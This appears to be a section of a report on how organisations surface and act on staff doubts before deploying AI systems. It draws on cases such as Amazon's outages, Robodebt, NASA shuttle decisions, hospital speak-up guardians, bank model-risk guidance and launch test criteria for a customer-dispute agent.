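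The March report was about Amazon's shopping website. The site and app had gone down for nearly six hours that month, leaving customers unable to pay or see prices, and the company blamed a faulty software deployment. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, wrote to staff that the site's availability had "not been good recently" and asked them to attend a weekly meeting that is normally optional. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The contributing factors it listed included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI whose safeguards were not yet fully established. According to the Financial Times, the note also said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes.

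Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the newspaper saw two versions of the document and that somebody deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. She also cites CNBC's reporting that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site.

Amazon published its second rebuttal that week. It said the meeting was a routine weekly review, the outages discussed were unrelated, and only one involved AI tools. According to Amazon, an engineer in that case had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said none of the outages involved code written by AI, and that it had addressed the problem and updated its internal guidance. It denied that AWS was involved in the incidents or that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using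 AI tools. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, without specifying which ones.

*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the same denial of the sign-off rule. The note may have described a plan that Amazon later dropped, or the newspaper may have misread the note. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the rule as fact, so anyone who read only that article would believe it was in force.

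In its rebuttal, Amazon says the cause of the single AI-related outage "was unrelated to AI", but then says an engineer had acted on inaccurate advice from an AI tool, which is hard to follow. Its explanation is that its systems should not have let one engineer's mistake spread so far. That may well be the more useful thing to fix, but the bad advice still started the sequence.

The senior employee told a reporter after the outages that they had been foreseeable. No published account shows that this person, or anyone else, had warned a manager before December. Engineers may have kept their doubts to themselves, or someone may have warned a manager and the warning stopped there or at some later point. Several engineers also told the newspaper that job cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents each day, but Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the outages.

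The deleted line is also a poor example of bad news being softened on its way up, because Treadwell, the most senior person involved, had reportedly written about the missing safeguards himself. Deleting the line would instead have kept it from the engineers at the meeting. If Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI, the deletion corrected an exaggeration. But if the first version was right, the engineers discussed the outages without one of the suspected causes in front of them.

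### Where each warning stopped

| Warning | Where it stopped | Which view it supports | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's email at Uber | The recipients did not act before the crash | Leaders are told and go ahead | Moderate, because nobody knows who had read it |
| Legal advice on Robodebt | Between the minister's briefing and Cabinet | Warnings weaken on the way up | Strong, from a public inquiry |
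| Staff objections to Robodebt | Senior officials heard them and continued | Leaders are told and go ahead | Strong, from the same inquiry |
| Testers' doubts about GPT-4o | The testers could not name the fault, and OpenAI preferred the metrics | Leaders discount doubts for defensible reasons, though wrongly here | Moderate, from the company's own account |
| Amazon employees' concerns about AI tools | Unknown | None clearly | Weak and disputed |
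| Poor test results for GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not stop, and OpenAI shelved the model | None, because the doubt worked | Moderate, from press reports and a company official |

None of the rows clearly supports the view that engineers see faults and keep quiet, partly because an engineer who says nothing leaves no email for an inquiry to find and seldom volunteers the fact afterwards. Uber's trainers may have kept their unease to themselves. A former Uber analyst who reviewed incidents told Wired that a friend from work had texted him after the crash, "It finally happened." At least one other employee had apparently expected a death, but there is no record of whom that person had told.

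The second pattern is that going around the hierarchy did not guarantee an answer. Miller and Taylor both wrote directly to the top, and their warnings arrived in full. A bank that gave its tester a direct line to the launch committee would have kept reports from being softened on the way up, but the committee could still have failed to reply.

The OpenAI cases suggest that the form of a doubt matters as well as the route it takes to decision-makers. Decision-makers favored a set of metrics over testers' impressions, while a failed test stopped a launch. Hard numbers are not always enough, though, since Miller's warning failed even though he had counted damaged cars.

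### Why the warnings look clearer now

All the failures in the table came to light because something went wrong. As in the example of the bank's staff tools, nobody investigates launches that went well despite engineers' doubts. The GPT-6.1 case is different because OpenAI never released the model, so nobody can see whether it would have done serious harm or whether the tests were too strict.

Starting from a failure can mislead by making an earlier warning look prophetic. Miller sent his email five days before the crash, but that timing is weak evidence that the email was especially perceptive. The cars had been operating with one person since the autumn, and a crash in January would have been no more surprising. If somebody at Uber sent the executives a similar email every two months, investigators would find a warning within the 60 days before any crash, and about one crash in twelve would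 come within five days after one. The email's request for a second operator is stronger evidence, because it matched what went wrong.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read a warning. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people judged that ending more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. An investigator who reads "felt slightly off" after the GPT-4o launch will see a missed alarm, but in the week before, it may have been one remark among hundreds, many about problems that came to nothing. The senior Amazon employee's word "foreseeable" may reflect the same effect, or it may fairly describe what engineers had been saying for months.

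Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by relying on documents written at the time, as the Royal Commission did with the 2014 legal advice. They can also make it easier for witnesses to be honest. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages, so a company has less to fear from its conclusions. But better evidence about failures doesn't make up for the missing evidence about successes.

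To find out how well a warning predicts failure, a researcher would have to examine both launches that failed and launches that went well. Suppose 2 per cent of launches fail seriously, and the researcher searches the records of 50 that failed and 50 that went well for doubts written down before the launch. In 40 of the failures, an engineer had objected. The table shows how the significance of that finding depends on how many of the successful launches also drew objections. All the numbers are invented.

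| Successful launches with a written doubt | Chance of serious failure after a doubt |
|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 2.6% |
| 15 of 50 | 5.2% |
| 5 of 50 | 14% |

In the top row, doubts are so common that hearing one should hardly change the committee's mind. In the bottom row, a launch that drew a doubt is seven times as likely to fail seriously as the average launch, which would be enough to hold back even the bank's staff tool, with its 10 per cent threshold. Inquiries such as the NTSB's and the Royal Commission's can supply only the 40 failures, which are the same in every row.

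A bank with a few dozen launches a year could collect the missing figure with little effort. It would save the doubts that engineers put in writing before each launch and review them a year later, including those about systems that caused no trouble. It would learn which kinds of doubt tend to be right, and perhaps which engineers. It would still have no way of knowing whether doubts about the launches it cancelled were right.

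## Which channels get a concern heard and answered?

Miller at Uber and Taylor at the Department of Human Services each had to decide for themselves whom to write to. Some industries have set up permanent channels that settle in advance who will read a concern and how the organisation should treat the person who raised it, though these channels still depend on somebody choosing to speak.

### Aviation reports that go to NASA

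In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between its crew and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but there was no system for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

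The US government opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976 to fill that gap. It works in four steps.

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a voluntary report of an error or hazard.
2. Analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions. By NASA's count, they have flown more than 175,000 hours between them.
3. NASA removes anything that could identify the reporter, and sends back the part of the form with the name on it as proof of filing.
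4. NASA alerts the authorities to urgent hazards and publishes anonymous reports in a database.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system but doesn't run it. The FAA recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, a page from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA now also runs a similar system for US railways.

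The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* regulation bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA also waives the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who broke a rule by accident, filed a report within ten days and has no violation in the past five years. This leaves a pilot who made an honest mistake better off for reporting it, whereas most channels promise only that speaking up won't leave a person worse off. A bank could copy the idea by treating a fault that a team reports before launch more leniently than one it kept to itself.

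Aviation workers use the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Linda Connell, then its director, told InvestigateWest that the number of reports was setting records while funding had been flat since 1997, and that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days. But nobody can say how many crashes the system has prevented. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online guide, warns against drawing statistics from the number of reports because people choose what to send in. People who file a report get proof of filing but no decision about the hazard.

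The United crew's experience is relevant to firms adopting AI because many of them rent the same models. If a tester at one bank finds that an agent confuses similar payments, a second bank using the same model has no obvious way to hear about it.

### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, gives its staff two formal ways to disagree. An employee who helps write or review a document can file a "non-concurrence" instead of signing off on it, and managers must respond in writing. An employee who disagrees with a decision the agency has already made, or with the answer to a non-concurrence, can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of colleagues, including one chosen from names the employee suggests, investigates and reports to a senior manager, who decides and gives reasons. The employee can appeal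 that decision. The NRC (2014) describes the process as a way to bring staff views to the highest levels of its management.

This is meant to provide the written answer from someone in authority that Miller never got, but many of the staff don't trust it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* summarises surveys in which only 15 per cent of NRC staff were willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and 53 per cent said their co-workers would not use the non-concurrence process. The Union is an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General, an internal watchdog, also found in a staff survey that employees feared negative consequences if they used either process.

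Some of this reluctance may be harmless, since the NRC encourages people to settle disagreements in conversation first. The accounts of people who used the formal process are more worrying. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) discusses a 100-page study of reprisals that Renee Pedersen, who had managed both programmes for years, completed in January 2018. Everyone who answered a 2016 survey of people who had used the programme felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement, according to Utility Dive, which cites Lochbaum. The programme has few users, and someone who lost an argument may be quick to see retaliation. But a colleague who hears such a story may well decide not to file.

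The NRC has tried repeatedly to improve its programme for differing professional opinions. Its inspector general audited the programme in 2000, and a special panel then reviewed it. The agency announced changes in 2014, and *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reported on another attempt. Differing professional opinions were still a main subject of an outside report by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). Problems may persist because a procedure can guarantee an objection a fair hearing but has much less control over which assignments the objector gets afterwards.

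### Guardians in English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) introduced Freedom to Speak Up guardians in October 2016, after inquiries into poor hospital care found that staff who raised concerns often suffered for it. Every NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals or other health services) must appoint one. Workers who don't want to go to a manager, or who did and weren't helped, can contact the guardian in confidence. The guardian takes the concern to someone who can deal with it, presses for a timely response and makes sure the worker hears the outcome. Guardians also ask whether the worker would speak up again.

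The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) shows how their work has grown.

| | 2017/18 | 2021/22 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 7,087 | 20,362 | 37,770 |
| Raised anonymously | 17.7% | 10.4% | 12.4% |
| About patient safety or quality | 32.0% | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Involved harm to the person for speaking up, in that person's view | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

More than five times as many people now use the channel, and a smaller share report suffering for using it. But the number of cases fell slightly in the last year, and satisfaction has been falling for longer. In 2019/20, 85.3 per cent of those who gave feedback said they would speak up again, compared with 75.9 per cent in 2025/26. The share who said "no" hardly changed, while the share who said "I don't know" rose from 6.5 to 14.3 per cent. The latest figures cover only about a quarter of cases, because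 most people gave no feedback.

More staff doubt that their organisation will act on a concern than doubt that it is safe to raise one. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) reports that in the 2025 NHS staff survey 71.1 per cent felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5 per cent trusted their organisation to act on them. For concerns of any kind, the figures were 61.5 and 47.6 per cent. The Office calls this an "action gap" and warns that it could undermine the whole scheme.

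An independent evaluation suggests one reason is that many guardians lack time for the role. For *Implementation of ‘Freedom to Speak Up Guardians’* (2022), Jones, Maben and colleagues interviewed 87 guardians and spent three months in each of six trusts. Some guardians worked full time on the role, while others fitted it around another job with little time or money for it. Most trusts had chosen to invest very little in it. Many guardians said that lack of time kept them from responding properly to concerns and learning from patterns across cases. The researchers thought the role varied too much between trusts for simple comparisons of how well it worked, and suspected that their interviewees were more favourable to it than average.

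The government closed the National Guardian's Office on 30 June 2026, following a review of patient safety by Penny Dash. The guardians remain, but NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* explains that NHS England, which oversees the service, now supports them and collects the data, while trusts take more responsibility for making the scheme work. The Office's special reviews have ended. During the consultation, some people welcomed NHS England's added authority, and others feared that guardians would hesitate to approach a regulator. In April, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026), the Health Service Journal quoted experts who expected a "chilling effect" on staff. It's too early to tell whether they were right.

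### Hotlines and later lawsuits

A hotline is more familiar in business. US law has required public companies to have an internal reporting system since 2002, originally for accounting complaints. An employee phones or fills in a form, anonymously or by name, and managers review the report and record what they did about it.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from the largest provider of these reporting systems. Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits. The same researchers summarised an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). In that version, companies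 whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between companies) had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements. Heavier use was not associated with more complaints to regulators.

The researchers couldn't show that the reports caused the difference. The companies with the busiest systems were also more profitable, and companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less, so a well-run company may have both a working hotline and fewer lawsuits. Still, the results count against the fear that inviting complaints creates legal trouble on average.

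Reporting systems can also barely work in practice. *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), a field investigation from Harvard Business School, identifies several differences between how hotlines look on paper and how they work. A bank could check its own hotline by submitting a realistic test report and timing the answer.

Personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment made up 54.9 per cent of the reports Stubben and Welch analysed, and workplace safety only 8.1 per cent. The guardians also hear mostly about how people behave. A doubt about an AI agent would be unusual in either channel, and the person who receives it may not know what to do with it. A bank that relies on its general hotline for reports of AI faults should at least make sure that someone who can rerun a conversation reads those reports.

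Stubben, Burris and colleagues found in *Not just hearsay and rumor* that managers were more likely to believe and act on second-hand reports than on first-hand ones, perhaps because people pass on only the stories they find convincing. An engineer who fears exposure could therefore ask a colleague to file the report without necessarily weakening it.

### Why few reports can be a bad sign

In a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found higher recorded error rates in units where nurses thought well of their manager and worked well together. The most likely explanation was that these nurses were more willing to report errors, not that they made more of them. Eight units are a small sample, but the hotline study has far more data and suggests the same thing.

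A team with 40 faults that reports a fifth of them sends in eight reports. A team with 20 faults that reports four fifths of them sends in 16, so it looks twice as bad although it has half as many faults.

Li and Zhao (2026) call one version of this mistake "silence-induced false stability" in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*. Suppose staff handle 300 conversations with the agent and report no new kind of fault. If they would have reported any they saw, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a new kind appearing in the next conversation is below about 1 per cent (3 divided by the number of conversations). If they report only 30 per cent of the faults they see, the limit rises to about 3.3 per cent. If they have stopped reporting, the lack of reports gives the bank no evidence about how likely a new kind of fault is.

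The bank can estimate what share of faults its staff report by planting some itself. Suppose it puts ten known faults into a test copy of the agent, and testers report three of them along with 12 genuine faults. If they report genuine faults at the same rate as planted ones, there are about 40 genuine faults, of which 28 are still unreported. With only ten planted faults the estimate is rough, and the true number could be anywhere from about 18 to 180. It would still show the committee that there are more faults than the 12 reported.

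### Betting on the launch

Employees can express doubts through a prediction market without making a complaint. The firm creates a contract that pays, say, $1 if a stated event happens, and employees buy and sell it. If the price is 70 cents, the traders as a group think the event is about 70 per cent likely. The bank could offer a contract that pays if staff find more than six errors in the agent's first 300 disputes. A tester who expects more could buy it cheaply without writing a memo or embarrassing the programme director.

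Firms have used prediction markets to forecast sales and product launch dates. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) examines those at Google, Ford and an anonymous third company. The markets had few traders and small rewards, and some traders had a stake in the outcome. They still beat the firms' expert forecasts, reducing the average squared error by up to 25 per cent.

Google's prediction market was biased towards optimism, although less so as traders gained experience. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* that its participants, especially the successful ones, were disproportionately engineers and other quantitative staff. A market can therefore collect engineers' opinions and still produce forecasts that are too optimistic, like those of the programmers who overestimated how much time AI saved them.

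The prediction markets were accurate, but they didn't last. Information Transfer Economics (2015) relays a comment by the economist Robin Hanson that whether they "worked" depends on the meaning of the word, because the companies had discontinued them. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) reports that Google later started a new one. The report was written for Upstart, a lender that uses AI and was considering such markets itself.

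For a launch decision, the main weakness of a prediction market is that the committee sees a price but not the reasons behind it. If the contract on failure rises to 70 cents, the committee knows that people are worried but not that the agent confuses similar payments, and nobody is required to respond. Anyone who has bet on failure also gains if the launch goes badly, so the bank would have to exclude people who could cause an error. For one agent with a dozen knowledgeable staff, asking each of them for a private written estimate would probably give most of the benefit with less trouble.

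### What a false alarm costs

Every channel that makes it easier to raise concerns will also bring in more mistaken reports, and some dishonest ones. Stubben and Welch mention that employees who expect to be fired may file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection.

Even honest mistakes take time to check. Suppose the bank's AI channel receives six reports a week and its one reviewer can check five. After a year, 52 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait more than ten weeks, by which time the agent may have launched. The channel would still be open, but staff would learn not to expect an answer. Slightly more reviewing capacity would prevent the backlog. So would better reports, because a reviewer can rerun an attached conversation in minutes but might spend a day trying to reproduce "the agent gets disputes wrong".

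The bigger cost depends on how the firm responds to a report. In the earlier example, testing a doubtful system cost a tenth as much as delaying its launch. When a report leads to a quick test instead of an automatic hold, the firm can afford many more false alarms, and engineers have less reason to wait for proof before raising a concern.

### A useful report about an AI system

A good report on the wrong payment could fit on half a page:

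- **Input:** the customer asked to dispute a $40 charge and had two from the same shop that day. The transcript and the version of the agent are attached.
- **Output:** the agent disputed the earlier charge. The customer meant the later one.
- **Frequency:** six of ten runs went wrong. About 2 per cent of customers who dispute a payment have two similar charges.
- **Consequence:** at 10,000 disputes a month, about 120 customers would have the wrong payment disputed. The bank can reverse it if it finds out.

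Li and Zhao would add a line about what the agent needed to know. They argue that firms usually give an AI system the normal rule and leave out the cases where that rule fails. A report should therefore compare a case where the rule worked with one where it didn't, and name the fact that differed. Here, that fact is how many charges match the customer's description, and if more than one does, the agent should ask. This turns the complaint into an instruction the team can test, but Li and Zhao offer no data on whether the method improves real systems.

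The deadline for a reply needs to suit the harm. EU whistleblower law gives firms three months to provide feedback, and in that time the agent would dispute the wrong payment for about 360 customers. Before launch, the reply could be due by the time the committee votes. After launch, a fault that moves customers' money might need an answer within a day, from a named person who can lower the agent's limit or stop it from disputing payments. The bank can still answer an anonymous reporter by posting the reply under a case number.

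Keeping detailed records can also make people less willing to contribute to them. Li and Zhao point to copier technicians who shared stories of difficult repairs among themselves. If a firm records such stories as dated, searchable entries with names attached, people may leave out their own mistakes or stop contributing. This is an argument rather than a measured effect, but it fits the evidence on why people keep quiet. An AI system makes the problem worse because a firm may want to keep the records indefinitely to train or instruct it.

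Li and Zhao suggest separating the original account from the lesson drawn from it, and keeping both apart from performance reviews. NASA similarly questions the reporter first and then removes the name. This may not protect anyone at the bank, because if only one person tests disputes, everyone will know who reported the wrong payment. The tester's protection then depends on the bank not using the record against them.

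### Features that recur

| Channel | Who receives the concern | Protection for the speaker | Must anyone reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports | NASA, outside both employer and regulator | No names, and no penalty for many honest mistakes | No |
| Nuclear dissent process | A panel of colleagues, then a senior manager | A ban on retaliation, which many staff don't trust | Yes, in writing |
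| Hospital guardians | A guardian the trust appoints | Confidentiality | The guardian presses for a reply |
| Company hotlines | The firm's management | Optional anonymity | It depends on the firm |
| Prediction markets | Anyone who sees the price | Traders don't have to give reasons | No |

Four features recur in the channels that people use and that produce results: the recipient doesn't answer to the manager whose project is in question, speaking up carries little risk, someone has to reply, and the concern reaches a person who can act on it. No channel in the table fully has all four. The evidence isn't enough to rank the features, because nobody has changed one at a time and compared the results, and because these channels mostly handle matters very different from AI reliability.

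The nuclear regulator guarantees an answer, but most staff won't use the process. The hospital guardians attract tens of thousands of cases, but they can only press managers to act, and nearly half the staff don't trust the hospital to do so. A bank that copied only one of these arrangements could expect the same complaint from its testers. It could instead send their reports to a risk officer outside the programme director's department, and let that officer limit what the agent may do until someone has answered.

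## Which checks show a fault without anyone having to complain?

Every channel in the previous section depends on somebody deciding to use it, but other checks run whether or not anyone is worried. For example, a reviewer tests the agent before every launch, and staff count its errors every month afterwards. The bank's tester still knows things nobody else does, but answering a reviewer's question takes less courage than volunteering an objection.

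### Independent review in banks

Banks used mathematical models to approve loans and price investments long before they used language models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks, SR 11-7. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) explains as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes". A review that finds the wrong payment but changes nothing does not meet that standard.

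The regulators thought effective challenge needed incentives, competence and influence. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a version of the same text from the agency that insures bank deposits, explains what each involves. Reviewers should have no stake in whether the model passes, and their pay should reward critical reviews. They should understand both the model and the business that uses it. They also need explicit authority to take their findings higher, and a boss senior enough to get problems fixed. A bank can show that its reviewers have influence by pointing to models it changed because of their reviews.

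If a review finds serious faults in a model, the FDIC expects the bank not to use it, or to use it only under very tight limits, until somebody fixes the faults. The bank should tell senior management in writing if it can't test a model properly before using it. Under these rules, a reviewer from the risk department would have written test conversations for the agent, asked the tester for the full list of failures and reported to someone other than the programme director.

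The people who use a model are weaker judges of it because they tend to question results that hurt them and accept results that help them. They may also conclude that a model is safe because its decisions have turned out well so far. Requiring a second engineer's sign-off can have a similar weakness if both engineers are responsible for meeting the same deadline. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* attributes such a rule to Amazon, but Amazon denies introducing it.

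The FDIC also wants banks to record every override (a case where staff ignore, change or reverse a model's output) and find out why it happened. Frequent overrides often mean that the model needs revising. At the bank, a colleague corrects a handful of the agent's records by hand every evening. The colleague may think of this as tidying up and never mention it to a manager. If the bank counted the corrections, the launch committee would see how often they happen without anyone having to complain.

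### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new text as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and still calls for challengers with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change.

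But the regulators will no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. They now accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is finished, with closer monitoring or limits in the meantime. They also write that the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. This last change is smaller than it looks, because the earlier guidance already judged independence by actions and outcomes.

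The revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover the bank's agent. SR 11-7 didn't fit such systems well anyway, because it defined a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, and the agent mostly holds conversations and files forms. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded tools still fall under the general rules on managing risk. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* approves of removing a framework that didn't fit but regards the lack of a replacement as the real danger. It predicts that examiners will still want to know how each bank challenges its AI.

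In November, the OCC (2026) published a partial replacement. This framework for its examiners mainly covers generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "Super Intelligence" after a presidential order. It ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, so a simple program that can start a payment may need more control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. This is consistent with the earlier comparison between a staff tool and a customer-facing agent.

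Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Banks "may" require approval at set points in a system's life before the next step, and may monitor rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. A wrongly disputed payment is one such event, while a 94 per cent pass rate measures average performance.

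### Whether reviewers are heard

Bank reviewers have a formal power that the ethics workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues lacked, but it may not be enough. *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, a column on the trade website Risk.net, draws on conversations with senior people in banks' model risk departments. They said that boards note their warnings but rarely act urgently unless a regulator steps in, and that managers sometimes respond to an inconvenient result by pressing reviewers until it looks better. Reviewers felt their work counted for more at banks where the chief executive or chief risk officer was comfortable with numbers.

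The interviewees are anonymous, and people in any control department may feel that their bosses neglect them. But if the interviewees are right that most of the pressure comes from regulators, the April revision will have weakened independent review even though it kept the principle.

Reviewers are also short of time. *Model Risk Benchmarking*, Risk.net's 2026 study of 44 banks, found that AI was adding to their work while their resources stayed flat. Some banks, including large ones, were moving from testing before deployment to dealing with problems as they arose. One of the biggest American banks had between 2,500 and 4,999 models. The older guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, which would mean 10 to 20 reviews every working day at that bank. Many would have to be brief, and a brief review of the bank's agent might check only the pass rate.

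### NASA's technical authority

After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office that reported directly to its administrator, but in 2003 it lost Columbia after another warning had failed to change a decision. A piece of foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers tried three times to get photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, much as Thiokol's engineers had 17 years earlier. The safety staff who might have backed them depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

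The board recommended that NASA headquarters fund an independent technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would own the technical requirements, and it alone could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly. That last power matters because, before Challenger, the people responsible for flying on time had gradually redefined damage to the boosters' O-rings as acceptable.

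NASA eventually gave this role to three groups of specialists, in engineering, safety and health, each with its own reporting line to the top of the agency. When a specialist and a programme manager disagree, both take the dispute up their own reporting lines at the same time, to the administrator if necessary.

The arrangement had an early test in June 2006, when NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both stated on the record that they opposed flying until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because a crew with a damaged shuttle could shelter on the International Space Station. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

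One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, for the reason Feynman gave about Russian roulette. But the doubt reached the person with the power to act on it, in full and in writing, and he overruled it for a reason that others could examine. At Challenger's launch, the senior officials didn't know there was an objection. The bank could handle doubts much as they were handled in Griffin's case by naming one person outside the programme who alone can waive a launch requirement, and by making the committee record its reasons if it overrules that person.

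### The power to stop

In Toyota's car plants, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord that runs along the assembly line. The pull lights a signal and brings a team leader. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the workstation, and it restarts once they have. In a 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Kentucky, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that workers pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift on average, and that typically only one of those pulls stopped the line.

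A worker can pull the cord without proof, and a mistaken pull usually takes up a few seconds of a team leader's time. Pulls are so common that nobody stands out for making one. When an engineer asks a bank to postpone a launch, by contrast, the request is rare, public and expensive.

A running AI agent can have a control closer to the cord. For example, the bank could let any tester or call-centre supervisor switch off the agent's power to file disputes for four hours, after which only the risk officer could extend the pause. At 10,000 disputes a month, each four-hour pause would send about 55 to staff instead. That would cost little compared with the $500,000 launch delay in the earlier example, so the bank could tolerate many unnecessary stops. This control would still rely on somebody noticing a fault.

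People who work on responsible AI have asked for a stronger power, the ability to veto. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners. They most often complained that nobody was accountable, that incentives conflicted, and that their organisations acted only under pressure from outside, which is also what the bank reviewers told Risk.net. The researchers then presented early findings at a workshop during a machine-learning conference, and one of the resulting recommendations was to create "veto ability across levels". Nobody has compared firms that have such a veto with firms that don't.

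A permanent veto is also riskier to give people than a four-hour pause. If ten people could each block a launch permanently, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a sound system, about 40 per cent of sound systems would never launch. A temporary stop followed by a quick decision from somebody senior prevents most of these mistaken rejections.

The mechanism for switching off an agent also has to work. Most senior leaders in Monte Carlo's survey said they had authority to intervene. But Sekuj reports that 36 per cent of builders who thought their organisation had deployed agents too early could not disable a failing agent or return to an earlier version within minutes.

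### Turning a doubt into a launch criterion

A specific doubt can become a launch condition for the agent. For example, "The agent confuses similar payments" becomes "The agent may file disputes only if it correctly handles all 60 new test conversations that involve two similar charges". If the committee and the team agree on the condition weeks before launch, nobody has to prove at the last minute that the agent will fail. The committee can set the pass mark using the threshold that weighs the harm of a delay against the harm of a failure.

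The rule of three, also used in the earlier estimate from 300 conversations without a new kind of fault, gives the number of conversations the test needs. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without failing is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. For *p* = 1 per cent and *n* = 300, that is about 5 per cent, so after 300 cases without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent. When *n* is large, the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by *n*, so getting it below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

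The rule holds only under some conditions, and an AI project can easily break them:

- The cases must be independent. If a team makes 300 cases by rewording 30 situations ten times each, and the agent's success depends on the situation, it really has 30 cases. The limit is then about 10 per cent.
- The cases must resemble what customers will ask. If the test set contains nobody with two similar charges, the agent can pass a million cases and still dispute the wrong payments.
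- Somebody must recognise a failure when it happens, which is hard when a failed run ends cleanly.
- The agent must stay the same. A new model or a reworded prompt makes the result out of date.

The second condition explains why the 60 conversations in the criterion are so informative. If the agent gets all 60 right, the rule of three puts its failure rate with similar charges below 5 per cent. Only 2 per cent of customers who dispute a payment have such charges, so this fault would affect fewer than 0.1 per cent of all disputes. The bank would need 3,000 conversations to show the same thing with randomly chosen customers, but it needs only 60 because the tester knows where the agent fails.

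But requiring no failures can rule out good systems. An agent that fails in only 1 per cent of these cases would have a roughly even chance of making at least one mistake in the 60. The bank can be fairer by testing more cases and allowing a few failures. An agent that fails 5 per cent of the time has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing any one of the tests in the table.

| Test conversations | Failures allowed | Chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate passes |
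|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 55% |
| 95 | 1 | 75% |
| 155 | 3 | 93% |

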